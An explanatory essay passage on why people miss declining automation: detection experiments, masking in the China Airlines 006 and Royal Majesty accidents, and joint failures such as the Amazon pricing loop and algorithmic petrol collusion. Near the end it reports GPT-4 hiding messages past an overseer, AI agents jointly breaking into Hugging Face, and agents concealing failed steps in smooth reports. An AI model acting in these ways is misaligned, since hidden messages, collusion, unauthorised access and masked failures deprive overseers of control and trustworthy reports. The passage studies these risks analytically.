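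The greater sensitivity is expected mathematically, because errors stand out more when they are rare. CUSUM would need about 720 cases to detect a fall from 75 to 70 per cent, nearly double the 376 for a fall from 90 to 85. The greater caution is harder to explain. Chance accounts for some of it, since the number of errors in 100 trials varies more with the 75 per cent aid. A person who reported a decline whenever the count was at least three above average would raise a false alarm 28 per cent of the time with that aid and 20 per cent with the 90 per cent aid. The actual rates were 31 and 9 per cent, a much wider gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability creates a strong expectation, so people dismiss the first few errors as bad luck.

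How far short of perfect did these people fall? Imagine an observer who knows the aid's starting reliability exactly, counts the errors in all 100 trials, and makes false reports as often as the typical participant did. If the errors fall at random, this observer and the participant compare as follows:

| Starting reliability | Loss | Typical participant reports a decline | Perfect observer reports a decline |
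|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 points | 31% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 68% | 73% |
| 75% | 10 points | 91% | 95% |
| 90% | 0 points | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 55% | 57% |
| 90% | 10 points | 94% | 93% |

Participants do surprisingly well, almost matching the perfect observer. In the last row they even do better, so the result probably shouldn't be taken literally. Their figures come from a curve fitted to three sizes of loss, and if the experimenters spread the errors evenly instead of at random, the task was easier than this comparison assumes. The figures also describe a typical participant, and individuals varied widely. With the 90 per cent aid, someone one standard deviation more cautious than average would make false reports about 1 per cent of the time, and someone one standard deviation less cautious about 39 per cent of the time. Still, it would be hard to argue from these data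 that people are bad at noticing small declines. When participants missed a five-point loss, the main reason seems to be that 100 trials contained too little evidence of it.

These results are better read as an upper limit on what people can do than as a guide to ordinary supervision, for two reasons. First, the experimenters had told everyone to watch for a decline, and reliability did decline in two scenarios out of three, whereas a supervisor at work may go years without seeing a decline. Second, a supervisor has other things to do, and the flight-simulator studies showed that people who monitor well when they have nothing else to do can monitor badly when they also have to steer.

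The other reason is that the decline wasn't gradual. Tan and colleagues describe a single size of loss for each scenario, measured against training, and don't mention a loss that grows during the 100 trials. "Degradation" here seems to mean that reliability dropped suddenly and silently at the end of training, then stayed at the lower level. The experiment shows how the size of a drop affects detection, but not how its speed does.

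### Reporting changes that never happened

The 31 per cent of false reports shows that people can be too quick as well as too slow. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) found many more false reports when people decided for themselves how long to watch. Twenty students in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, correctly 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. When a student felt they understood how reliable the robot was, they pressed a button, and the robot's reliability instantly rose, fell or stayed the same. The student kept watching until they were confident about the new level, then reported whether and in which direction it had changed.

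Participants were right 67 per cent of the time when the robot's reliability had changed by 50 points and 48 per cent of the time when it had changed by 25. When its reliability had not changed, they usually reported a change anyway. They were right in only 36 per cent of those cases, barely better than picking one of the three answers at random.

The participants had stopped watching too early, after a median of five to seven objects. CUSUM, a method for detecting changes, needs about eight objects at a threshold of 4.6 to detect a fall in the robot's success rate from 75 to 25 per cent, but about 32 to detect a fall from 75 to 50. Furuya and colleagues point out that counting successes over six objects would detect a rise from 50 to 75 per cent in 83 per cent of cases, while their participants detected it in only 50 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair, because the same counting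 rule would be right only 31 per cent of the time if the success rate had stayed at 50 per cent. The participants did badly partly because they made poor use of what they had seen and partly because they had seen so little. Students who watched for longer were right more often.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, offer an explanation of when people are too quick to detect a change and when they are too slow. In their experiments, a computer drew balls from an urn that contained mostly red ones, and it might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. The participants knew the mixture in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. To earn the most, they should have started predicting blue as soon as it was more likely than not that the switch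 had happened.

When the urns were nearly alike (60 per cent of one colour and 40 per cent of the other) and switches were rare, the students first predicted blue when the true chance of a switch was, on average, only 11 per cent. When the urns were very different (90 and 10 per cent) and switches were common, they waited until it was 90 per cent. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond to the balls in front of them and take too little account of the process that produced them. Three blue balls in a row look much the same in both cases, but they are far stronger evidence of a switch when the urns are very different.

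The 90 per cent figure overstates how slow the students were. With the very different urns, one blue ball raises the chance that the next one comes from the blue urn from 20 per cent to about 75, so even a perfect predictor would not switch until the chance was well past 50 per cent. This jump does not explain the 11 per cent figure. Overall, the students changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have.

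But people reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions of another Massey and Wu experiment, in which 40 participants stated the probability of a switch after each ball instead of predicting a colour. After a blue ball, they typically raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points when they should have raised it by about 16. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a number start from their last answer and adjust it too little, whereas people who predict a colour have to switch from one to the other. If so, the same supervisor might be slow to lower her estimate of a machine's reliability but quick to press a "Failure" button.

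A small decline in a machine that hardly ever changes resembles the urn experiments in which the urns were similar and switches were rare. If system neglect applies, people would raise too many false alarms in that situation, at least if they looked at every output. That makes the supervisor's slowness in the accident report more puzzling, and inattention may explain it. Perhaps people who miss a slow decline at work seldom look closely at the evidence, and would complain quickly if they did. The urn experiments can't confirm this, because they showed participants every ball.

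Practice doesn't reliably correct either error. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), a follow-up study, tested 12 combinations of urns and switching rates. People improved on average but learned almost nothing in some combinations. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. A supervisor of a very reliable machine sees few errors to learn from, and often nobody tells her afterwards when a decline began.

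### Does trust follow reliability down?

A supervisor who never reports a decline might still sense it and trust the machine less. Researchers test this by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly while a machine's performance varies.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants memorised a set of images and then had to pick them out over 40 trials. On each trial they made a choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and rated their trust in the aid. A failure by the aid changed trust more than a success did, and it reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The stronger effect of failures seems to favour early detection of a decline. But trust also seems to depend on consequences, so if a slowly failing machine's early errors don't hurt anyone, its supervisor's trust may fall less than the errors warrant.

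In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials of a task in which people identified the dominant colour in a display. For one group, reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent, and trust began high and fell with it. But trust also fell in another group, for whom reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Trust increased only in a second experiment, in which reliability started at 70 per cent. A fall in trust therefore doesn't prove that someone has detected a fall in reliability. The people in the improving group may have been reacting to the errors they saw at the beginning.

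A decline from 100 per cent reliability is also unusually easy to detect. A single error proves that the aid is no longer perfect, and if reliability fell evenly, half of the participants would have seen an error by about the 29th trial. If a real machine starts at 99 per cent, a single error doesn't prove that it has declined, because its supervisor expects occasional errors.

People may adjust their trust in the right direction but do so late. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people updated their judgements of an aid's reliability from experience, but those judgements often lagged behind its true state. Some lag is unavoidable, as the CUSUM figures show. Rittenberg and colleagues had no group whose aid dropped suddenly to 50 per cent, so their results can't show whether trust would have followed a sudden fall more closely.

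### A change in full view

The best comparison of gradual and sudden change comes from research on vision, where an experimenter can show the same change at different speeds. Psychologists call people's failure to notice large changes in a scene "change blindness". Before 2000, every published demonstration hid the change behind an interruption, such as a blink, a film cut or a briefly blank screen. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) removed the interruption and made the change gradual.

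Participants searched photographs for a single change. In one experiment an object, such as a house's chimney, appeared or disappeared, and in the other something changed colour. For some participants the picture changed in a smooth 12-second fade. Others saw the original picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Another group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what might change. In a preliminary test, nine people saw the original switch instantly to the altered version, with no blank screen.

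| How the change happened | Object changes found | Colour changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly, with no interruption | 97% | 92% |
| Suddenly, during a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| No change shown (guessing) | 16% | 20% |

The gradual change was far harder to find than an instant swap. People missed about a third of the object changes and two thirds of the colour changes, even though they were looking for a change and could watch all of it happen. They probably missed more than this, because lucky guesses would have counted as detections.

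But an instant swap also causes a flicker at the spot that changed, which draws the eye. The blank screen hides the flicker, so it allows a fairer comparison between sudden and gradual changes. In that comparison, most of the difference disappears. People found slightly more of the gradual object changes than the sudden ones, though the gap was small enough to be chance. They found ten percentage points fewer of the gradual colour changes, but with 12 people in each group this only just reached statistical significance. Simons and colleagues think the gradual object changes may have been easier to notice because a half-faded chimney looks odd, while a wall halfway between two colours looks normal. Later work on changing facial expressions found that people noticed sudden changes more often, by a wider margin, even with an interruption.

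Many automated systems have nothing like the flicker. A fraud filter that suddenly starts to miss a tenth of all fraud produces the same ordinary-looking list of approved payments as one that declined to that level over a year. If the photographs are any guide, the suddenness itself won't help its supervisor much, but an abrupt signal, such as a burst of complaints on one day, would.

Simons and colleagues also propose a reason why gradual changes might be harder to notice even without the flicker. People who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember the picture, so they study it. People who watch a continuous scene may assume that any change will catch their eye, so they don't memorise anything for comparison. In a pilot study, one participant studied the picture, closed her eyes until the fade was over, and then looked for the difference, in effect turning a gradual change into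 a sudden one. A supervisor who assumes that a machine's failure will be obvious has just as little reason to record how it performs today.

Simons and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, and the analogy with automation is loose. A photograph always contains all the evidence, so a viewer only has to look in the right place, whereas a supervisor has to infer reliability from errors scattered over many cases. The size of the change also had no clear effect on whether people found it in the photographs, but size made a large difference in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

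The photograph experiment is still the only direct comparison here between a gradual change and a sudden one of the same final size. The comparison is imperfect because a separate group saw the sudden change, and they saw the original picture for only a quarter of a second. Each automation experiment tested only one kind of change. Furuya and colleagues used sudden changes, as Tan and colleagues apparently did, while Rittenberg and colleagues changed reliability over hundreds of trials. The mathematics is enough to show that a gradual decline takes longer to detect. The claim that people are especially bad at detecting one, beyond the delay that even a perfect observer would have, rests on a few dozen people who looked at photographs.

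## How can automation hide its own deterioration?

In the experiments on gradual change, participants always had the evidence of a decline in front of them, even when it was hard to read. Some automated systems hide that evidence, an effect aviation researchers call masking. These systems compensate for a developing fault, so the visible result stays normal until they can no longer compensate.

### Steady results, rising effort

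Masking follows from how a control loop works. A controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, repeatedly compares the actual state of something with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. If a fault pushes the state away from its target, the controller pushes back harder. The fault then shows in how hard the controller is working but hardly shows in the result, which is what people usually watch.

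Suppose a house needs 5 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, and its boiler can supply up to 10. The insulation starts to fail, and each week the heat loss grows by 5 per cent of its original value.

| Week | Heat needed to stay at 20°C | Boiler output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 kW | 5 kW | 20°C |
| 10 | 7.5 kW | 7.5 kW | 20°C |
| 20 | 10 kW | 10 kW | 20°C |
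| 24 | 11 kW | 10 kW | 18.2°C |
| 30 | 12.5 kW | 10 kW | 16°C |

The insulation gets worse at a constant rate, but the owner sees 20 normal weeks and then a cold house. Even a perfect observer of the thermometer would detect nothing before week 20. The gas meter would have shown a 50 per cent rise in gas use by week 10.

The fault appears even more suddenly if somebody switches the controller off, because all of its compensation stops at once. Whoever takes over has to supply the missing effort without knowing how much the controller was providing. A pilot may have only seconds to do this, whereas a house takes hours to cool down.

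### The airliner that rolled over

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left to hold it level. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, which would have been the better remedy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the flight-recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show the loop reaching its limit:

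| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until 10:13:43, almost the only signs of the growing imbalance were a falling airspeed and the position of the wheel, which the captain wasn't holding and didn't normally include in his scan of the instruments. By 10:14, the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees.

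The pilot was watching the airspeed, and at 10:14:50 he switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster. Within four seconds the control wheel had returned to the centre, removing what was left of the correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he stabilised it at 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

The recorder shows that the aircraft was already in a 64-degree bank when the captain disengaged the autopilot. For 52 seconds, the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, had shown a growing bank to the right. People sometimes tell this story as if the aircraft had been level until the captain took over. For example, van den Eijkel (2023), in the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, writes that the aircraft rolled over when the captain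 disengaged the autopilot.

Masking explains why the captain didn't notice the problem early, but not why he missed it in the last minute, when the autopilot could no longer compensate and the evidence was on the display. The NTSB concluded that his attention had become fixed on the airspeed. It named his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Masking may still have made the lapse more likely, because the attitude indicator had given him no reason for concern while the autopilot was compensating.

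The investigators also thought he would probably have been more alert to the imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to correct for it himself. Flying by hand is a natural remedy for masking, but the accident can't show whether it works.

### Does flying by hand reveal the fault?

Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. People who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched. But in simulators of large jets, people who only monitored the flight were quicker to spot deviations from the flight path than those flying, possibly because flying took up so much of the pilots' attention.

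*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that automation can mask faults. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot encountered two gradual faults, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and pushed the nose upwards. The autopilot countered the icing by moving the control column forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further and the aircraft began to stall, meaning its wings lost lift.

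The experimenters told the pilots that the purpose was to evaluate the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights, two of them without any fault. The pilots talked as if a co-pilot were present, which let the experimenters record when each pilot first remarked that something was wrong.

| Fault | Control | Average time to notice | Noticed only as the stall began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | – |
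| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 seconds | – |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | 8 of 20 |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 seconds | 2 of 20 |

Flying by hand made no difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure. It helped them notice the icing about eight seconds sooner on average, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The average probably understates the benefit, because the stall alerted every pilot within 95 seconds, however long they would otherwise have taken.

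Twenty pilots are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the more dramatic gap in late detections, eight against two. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 3 and 11 per cent of the time, depending on how many pilots were late on both flights.

The two faults differed in what the instruments showed. Within seconds, a gauge showed the engine's manifold pressure falling, and 13 pilots noticed the failure from the gauge on autopilot, compared with seven flying by hand. The autopilot seems to have freed them to look at the instruments. It also hid the engine failure less than it hid the icing, because it controlled neither the throttle nor the rudder, and five pilots first noticed the loss of airspeed. No gauge showed the icing, so the only early clue was the effort needed to keep the nose down. Hand flying probably helps in that situation, but seems to lose its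 advantage once a display shows the fault.

Flying by hand doesn't always expose the problem. Two pilots flew the icing scenario manually and still noticed nothing until the stall. They had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it. A person flying manually is also a controller, and can hide a fault from himself. Other pilots deliberately stopped correcting for a moment to see what the aircraft would do, which reveals the force being corrected for while it is still small enough to handle.

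How the pilots monitored the autopilot may matter more than whether they used it. The simulator had back-driven controls, which move with the autopilot's inputs and so let pilots see how hard it is working. During the icing flight on autopilot, two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the other seven. In van den Eijkel's thesis, the median detection time was 69 seconds with hands on the column and 92 without. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have just been more careful monitors. In the engine failure, nobody named the column's movement as the first clue, although most had their hands on it.

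Pilots can't identify the fault just by feeling the effort, either. Only six pilots named icing as a plausible cause, while others suspected a jammed elevator or shifting cargo. The effort can even mislead them. In van den Eijkel's account of the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which killed everyone on board, the autopilot had turned the controls fully to the right against uneven thrust while the aircraft rolled slowly to the left. The crew seem to have taken the position of the controls as a sign that the aircraft was banking right, and they steered further left.

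The Delft results may not transfer directly to airliners. The pilots were using an unfamiliar cockpit and were probably more attentive than on an ordinary flight. In a passenger jet, both faults would also normally trigger alerts. But newer aircraft increasingly have controls that don't move with the autopilot, which would remove the clue that most helped these pilots with the icing.

### A ship that followed the wrong position

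The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, Lee and See's example of misuse, resembles masking because a machine kept everything looking normal while a problem grew. It differs in that no controller was compensating for the problem.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later, cutting off the satellite signals. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning can't account for sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot in the same format, and the autopilot, which wasn't programmed to recognise the change, continued to use them.

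In a masked failure, the controller has accurate information about the system's state and works harder to maintain it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot had the wrong position, so it kept the ship's *estimated* position on the planned route while wind and sea carried the real ship west. Monitoring the autopilot's effort wouldn't have helped, because it had stopped correcting for drift and was, if anything, doing less than before.

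The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. But after the cable came loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost exactly. The alarm never sounded, even though the ship ended up 17 nautical miles off course, more than 150 times the alarm limit.

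The receiver gave two warnings. It chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, and it displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room behind the bridge, where the officers probably couldn't hear the chirp, and the main console looked exactly as before. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise industry called this a "silent" failure mode, which fits what happened at the console but not in the chart room. The officers knew what the letters meant and copied positions from the receiver's screen every hour, yet all of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters.

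The crew also had several independent ways to find the error. Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, was working and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. If the ship drifted steadily, it moved about half a nautical mile further off course every hour, so a proper comparison of the two positions should have revealed an abnormal gap within a few hours. The depth alarm could have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

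On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and took it for the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 nautical miles to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He acknowledged his lookouts' reports of unexpected lights and of blue and white water ahead, but did nothing about them. The ship hit a sandbank near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, a little over 33 hours after it lost the satellite signal (Lee and See gave 24 hours). Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

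Even a perfect observer would have missed the failure if they could see only the main console, but with access to the whole bridge they would have caught it long before the grounding. The NTSB accordingly blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's training. It also recommended systems that compare readings from independent position receivers. A display of how much the autopilot was compensating could have helped the captain of Flight 006, but the officers on the *Royal Majesty* needed a second source of position data that didn't share the error.

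### Could AI agents hide failures in the same way?

When a step fails, AI agents can often continue by repeating the request, using another source, or writing a summary from whatever they managed to collect. Calling all of this masking is conjecture, because the evidence so far comes from aircraft and a ship.

Retries most closely resemble the control loop. Suppose an agent fetches a record from a database for each task and tries up to five times. If each attempt fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the task fails with probability *f*⁵, and the average number of attempts is (1 − *f*⁵)/(1 − *f*).

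| Attempts that fail | Tasks that fail | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00003% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.94 |
| 80% | 33% | 3.36 |

As with the boiler, the result stays nearly perfect while the effort rises, and then it deteriorates quickly. If a worsening database raises the failure rate per attempt from 5 to 20 per cent, a supervisor who sees only finished tasks will see about 3,000 of them, on average, before one fails. Someone who runs the cumulative-sum test on individual attempts would detect the change after about 33 attempts. This calculation holds only if the attempts fail independently. If the database goes down completely, all five attempts fail and the problem is obvious at once.

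An agent that falls back on another source is more like the *Royal Majesty*. For example, an agent might fail to reach a supplier's current price list and use a saved copy from last year. If its report presents the old prices in the usual format, the supervisor can't tell from a count of retries that they are out of date. The supervisor needs a label with the source and date, or an independent check. A second agent that reports the same price isn't an independent check if it read the same saved copy.

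Summaries fit the analogy least well. An agent that can open only 31 of 40 files and writes a fluent summary of those has left out the other nine rather than compensated for them, though the smooth prose may look as complete as the ship's console did. But an agent can also report that nine files wouldn't open, and then it has hidden nothing. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how often agents report such gaps and whether supervisors notice the unreported ones. An experimenter could measure both by removing some of an agent's sources partway through a task, then checking what its final report mentions and what the supervisor catches.

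## How can several automated systems fail together while each looks normal?

A masked fault can be traced to one place. Somebody who traced the *Royal Majesty*'s wrong position back far enough would have found a loose antenna cable. In a coordination failure, such as our invented example of the warehouse that fills with unwanted stock, an inspector can examine each system and find nothing broken. Real failures of this kind have caused financial losses and deaths.

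### Shared goals, clashing goals and unwanted cooperation

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify joint failures by the systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal act in ways that don't fit together.
- Conflict: systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
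- Collusion: systems cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Systems that each work well alone can fail together if they follow different conventions, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right. Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, extra training on how to make way for an emergency vehicle. One copy learned the US convention of moving to the right, and the other learned the Indian convention of moving to the left. Models without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. This was close to guaranteed because the experimenters taught the two models opposite rules. The experiment shows that training can make each model better suited to its own country but much worse at clearing a path together, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

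As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. An agent gains by taking a little more than its share, but the resource collapses if they all do. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of runs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

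Two pricing programs can collude without a secret agreement if each learns by trial and error that high prices are profitable as long as the other's prices stay high too. If agents exchange messages, reading them may not be enough to expose collusion. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Unwanted cooperation can also be cruder, as when OpenAI's agents jointly broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

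Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors separately from the systems' goals, because knowing the goals doesn't tell us how a failure develops. These factors include feedback loops and the spread of errors through a network. The best-known case of two pricing programs going wrong together was mainly a feedback loop.

### The $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

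The new copies belonged to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Eisen watched their prices for several days and worked out the pattern, as quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule made business sense. Profnath undercut its only rival by a fraction of a per cent, which wins the sale at almost no cost. Bordeebook's rule looks stranger, but Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* describes Eisen's theory about it. Bordeebook probably didn't own the book and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill the order, so it had to charge well above the other seller's price.

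Whether the two rules are safe depends on what they are paired with:

| Pricing rule | Rival | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Profnath's | A person who always charges $50 | Profnath's price stays at $49.92 |
| Bordeebook's | A person who always charges $50 | Bordeebook's price stays at $63.53 |
| Profnath's | Another seller with profnath's rule | Both prices fall by about 0.3% a cycle |
| Profnath's | Bordeebook | Both prices rise by about 26.8% a cycle |

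The last figure is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268. When profnath was charging $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule set a price of about $2.2 million. Ten more daily cycles raise that to $23.7 million, which matches the peak. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and stepped in.

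If the sellers had started at about $100, which is only a guess, the climb would have taken 52 days, and the price would have passed $1,000 with six weeks still to go. The failure triggered no alert, but anyone who looked at the listing during those six weeks would have known that something was wrong.

Eisen, quoted in Nanopolitan (2011), pointed out that neither program had a built-in "sanity check" on its prices. A cap would have limited how absurd the prices became, but it would also have removed the most obvious sign of the fault. With a cap of $500, new copies would have sat at or near $500 while used ones sold for $35, and the sellers might never have wondered why nobody was buying.

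Hammond and colleagues mention the case while discussing collusion, but it fits their definition of conflict better. Colluding sellers raise prices to make more money, but these two sellers raised theirs beyond what buyers would pay, and both would have been better off charging less.

### Why tests of each part miss the fault

The Amazon case shows why separate tests fail. If profnath's program multiplies its rival's price by *a* and bordeebook's multiplies by *b*, prices change by a factor of *a* × *b* each cycle, and they climb without limit whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1. A test of one program measures only *a* or only *b*. Neither number is wrong by itself, since bordeebook's markup would have been harmless against a rival that undercut it by 22 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent.

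According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that agents that are each safe may be unsafe together.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that safety tests on single agents cannot predict the dangers of several agents together. That is a little too strong, because anybody who knew both Amazon pricing rules and that each took the other's price as its input could have predicted the outcome with one multiplication. Testing bordeebook's program against a copy of itself would also have exposed the danger, because the price would have risen 61 per cent a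 cycle. A complete description of each system and of how the systems connect is enough to predict such dangers.

In practice, often nobody has both. The two Amazon sellers were separate businesses, and neither could see the other's rule. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by who governs them. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single supervisor can inspect and change everything only in the first case. The Amazon sellers were closer to the third, where a supervisor can oversee her own program very well and still be unable to see the fault.

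AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are even harder to predict, because nobody can write down their behaviour as a multiplication factor. Running them together may be the only way to find out what they will do. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, not counting larger groups, so there are soon more possible interactions than agents, and there may already be too many agents for one person to watch.

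### Two altimeters on one aircraft

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board, crashed on 25 February 2009 while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The crash involved two systems with the same goal, and the crew supervising them could see the readings from both. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009* explains what went wrong.

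The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. At 1,950 feet, the left one began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading and reduced the engines to idle, as it should just before touchdown. The autopilot, which controls the flight path, used the right altimeter, which still worked, and kept following the normal path down to the runway. With the engines at idle, it could hold that path only by raising the nose further and further, and the aircraft lost speed.

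For a while the approach looked normal at a glance, because the aircraft was where it should be and low power isn't unusual during a descent. The pilots reacted only when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off just below 500 feet. They applied full power too late. The crash killed nine people and injured 120, according to the Dutch Safety Board.

Each system responded correctly to the height it was using. The autothrottle cut thrust, as it should for an aircraft 8 feet below the runway, and the autopilot held the approach path, as it should at 1,950 feet. But this meant that one system was landing while the other was still approaching. The autopilot also masked the autothrottle's mistake, much as the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 masked a failing engine, except that here it was compensating for another automated system.

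The altimeter had broken, so this wasn't a pure joint failure, but the fault didn't make a crash inevitable. Albright notes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the same aircraft's autothrottle had gone into the same landing mode on two earlier flights. Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could cause this and judged that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. The design therefore depended on the pilots to notice when the two systems disagreed.

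Albright thinks the Dutch investigators blamed Boeing too much and the crew too little. He has a point, since the falling airspeed, the rising nose and the reading of −8 feet were all visible, and a perfect observer would have caught the problem. But Lacagnina (2010), in *Automation at Odds*, reports that there were three pilots in the cockpit, all qualified on the aircraft. The captain was acting as an instructor, and another was a safety pilot assigned to observe the flight. One person's carelessness doesn't fully explain why all three missed the falling airspeed. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, calls the accident an "automation surprise".

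The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm did not sound because the two positions it compared came from the same sensors. Flight 1951 had two independent altimeters whose readings differed by almost 2,000 feet. That difference was the clearest evidence of the fault, and detecting it required comparing the two readings.

### Petrol prices that rose together

The Amazon prices rose sharply within weeks, and the airliner crashed within minutes. A joint failure can also be slow and small enough that nobody has a reason to investigate.

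Many German petrol stations began to use pricing software in 2017. The programs adjust prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Assad and colleagues (2020) studied the software's effect on stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the regional wholesale price. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent where stations had local competitors, and by 28 per cent in markets with just two stations. The effect appeared only long after the stations adopted the software.

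The long delay before margins rose suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. If they had simply been better than people at setting prices, margins should have risen soon after the stations installed them. The evidence is indirect, because stations chose whether to adopt the software, and higher margins don't show what the programs had learned. Hammond and colleagues still consider the results strong evidence of collusion.

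A driver could hardly have noticed the rise in margins. Suppose that petrol costs €1.40 a litre and the station's margin is 10 cents. A 28 per cent rise in the margin adds 2.8 cents, or 2 per cent of the pump price, which is easily hidden by changes in the price of oil. The station's owner can see the rise more easily but has little reason to complain, because her program is making more money and so, by her own measure, working better. To find the problem, someone would have to compare many stations over a long period, which is the job of a competition authority and not of anyone who supervises a pricing program.

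### How teams of AI agents fail

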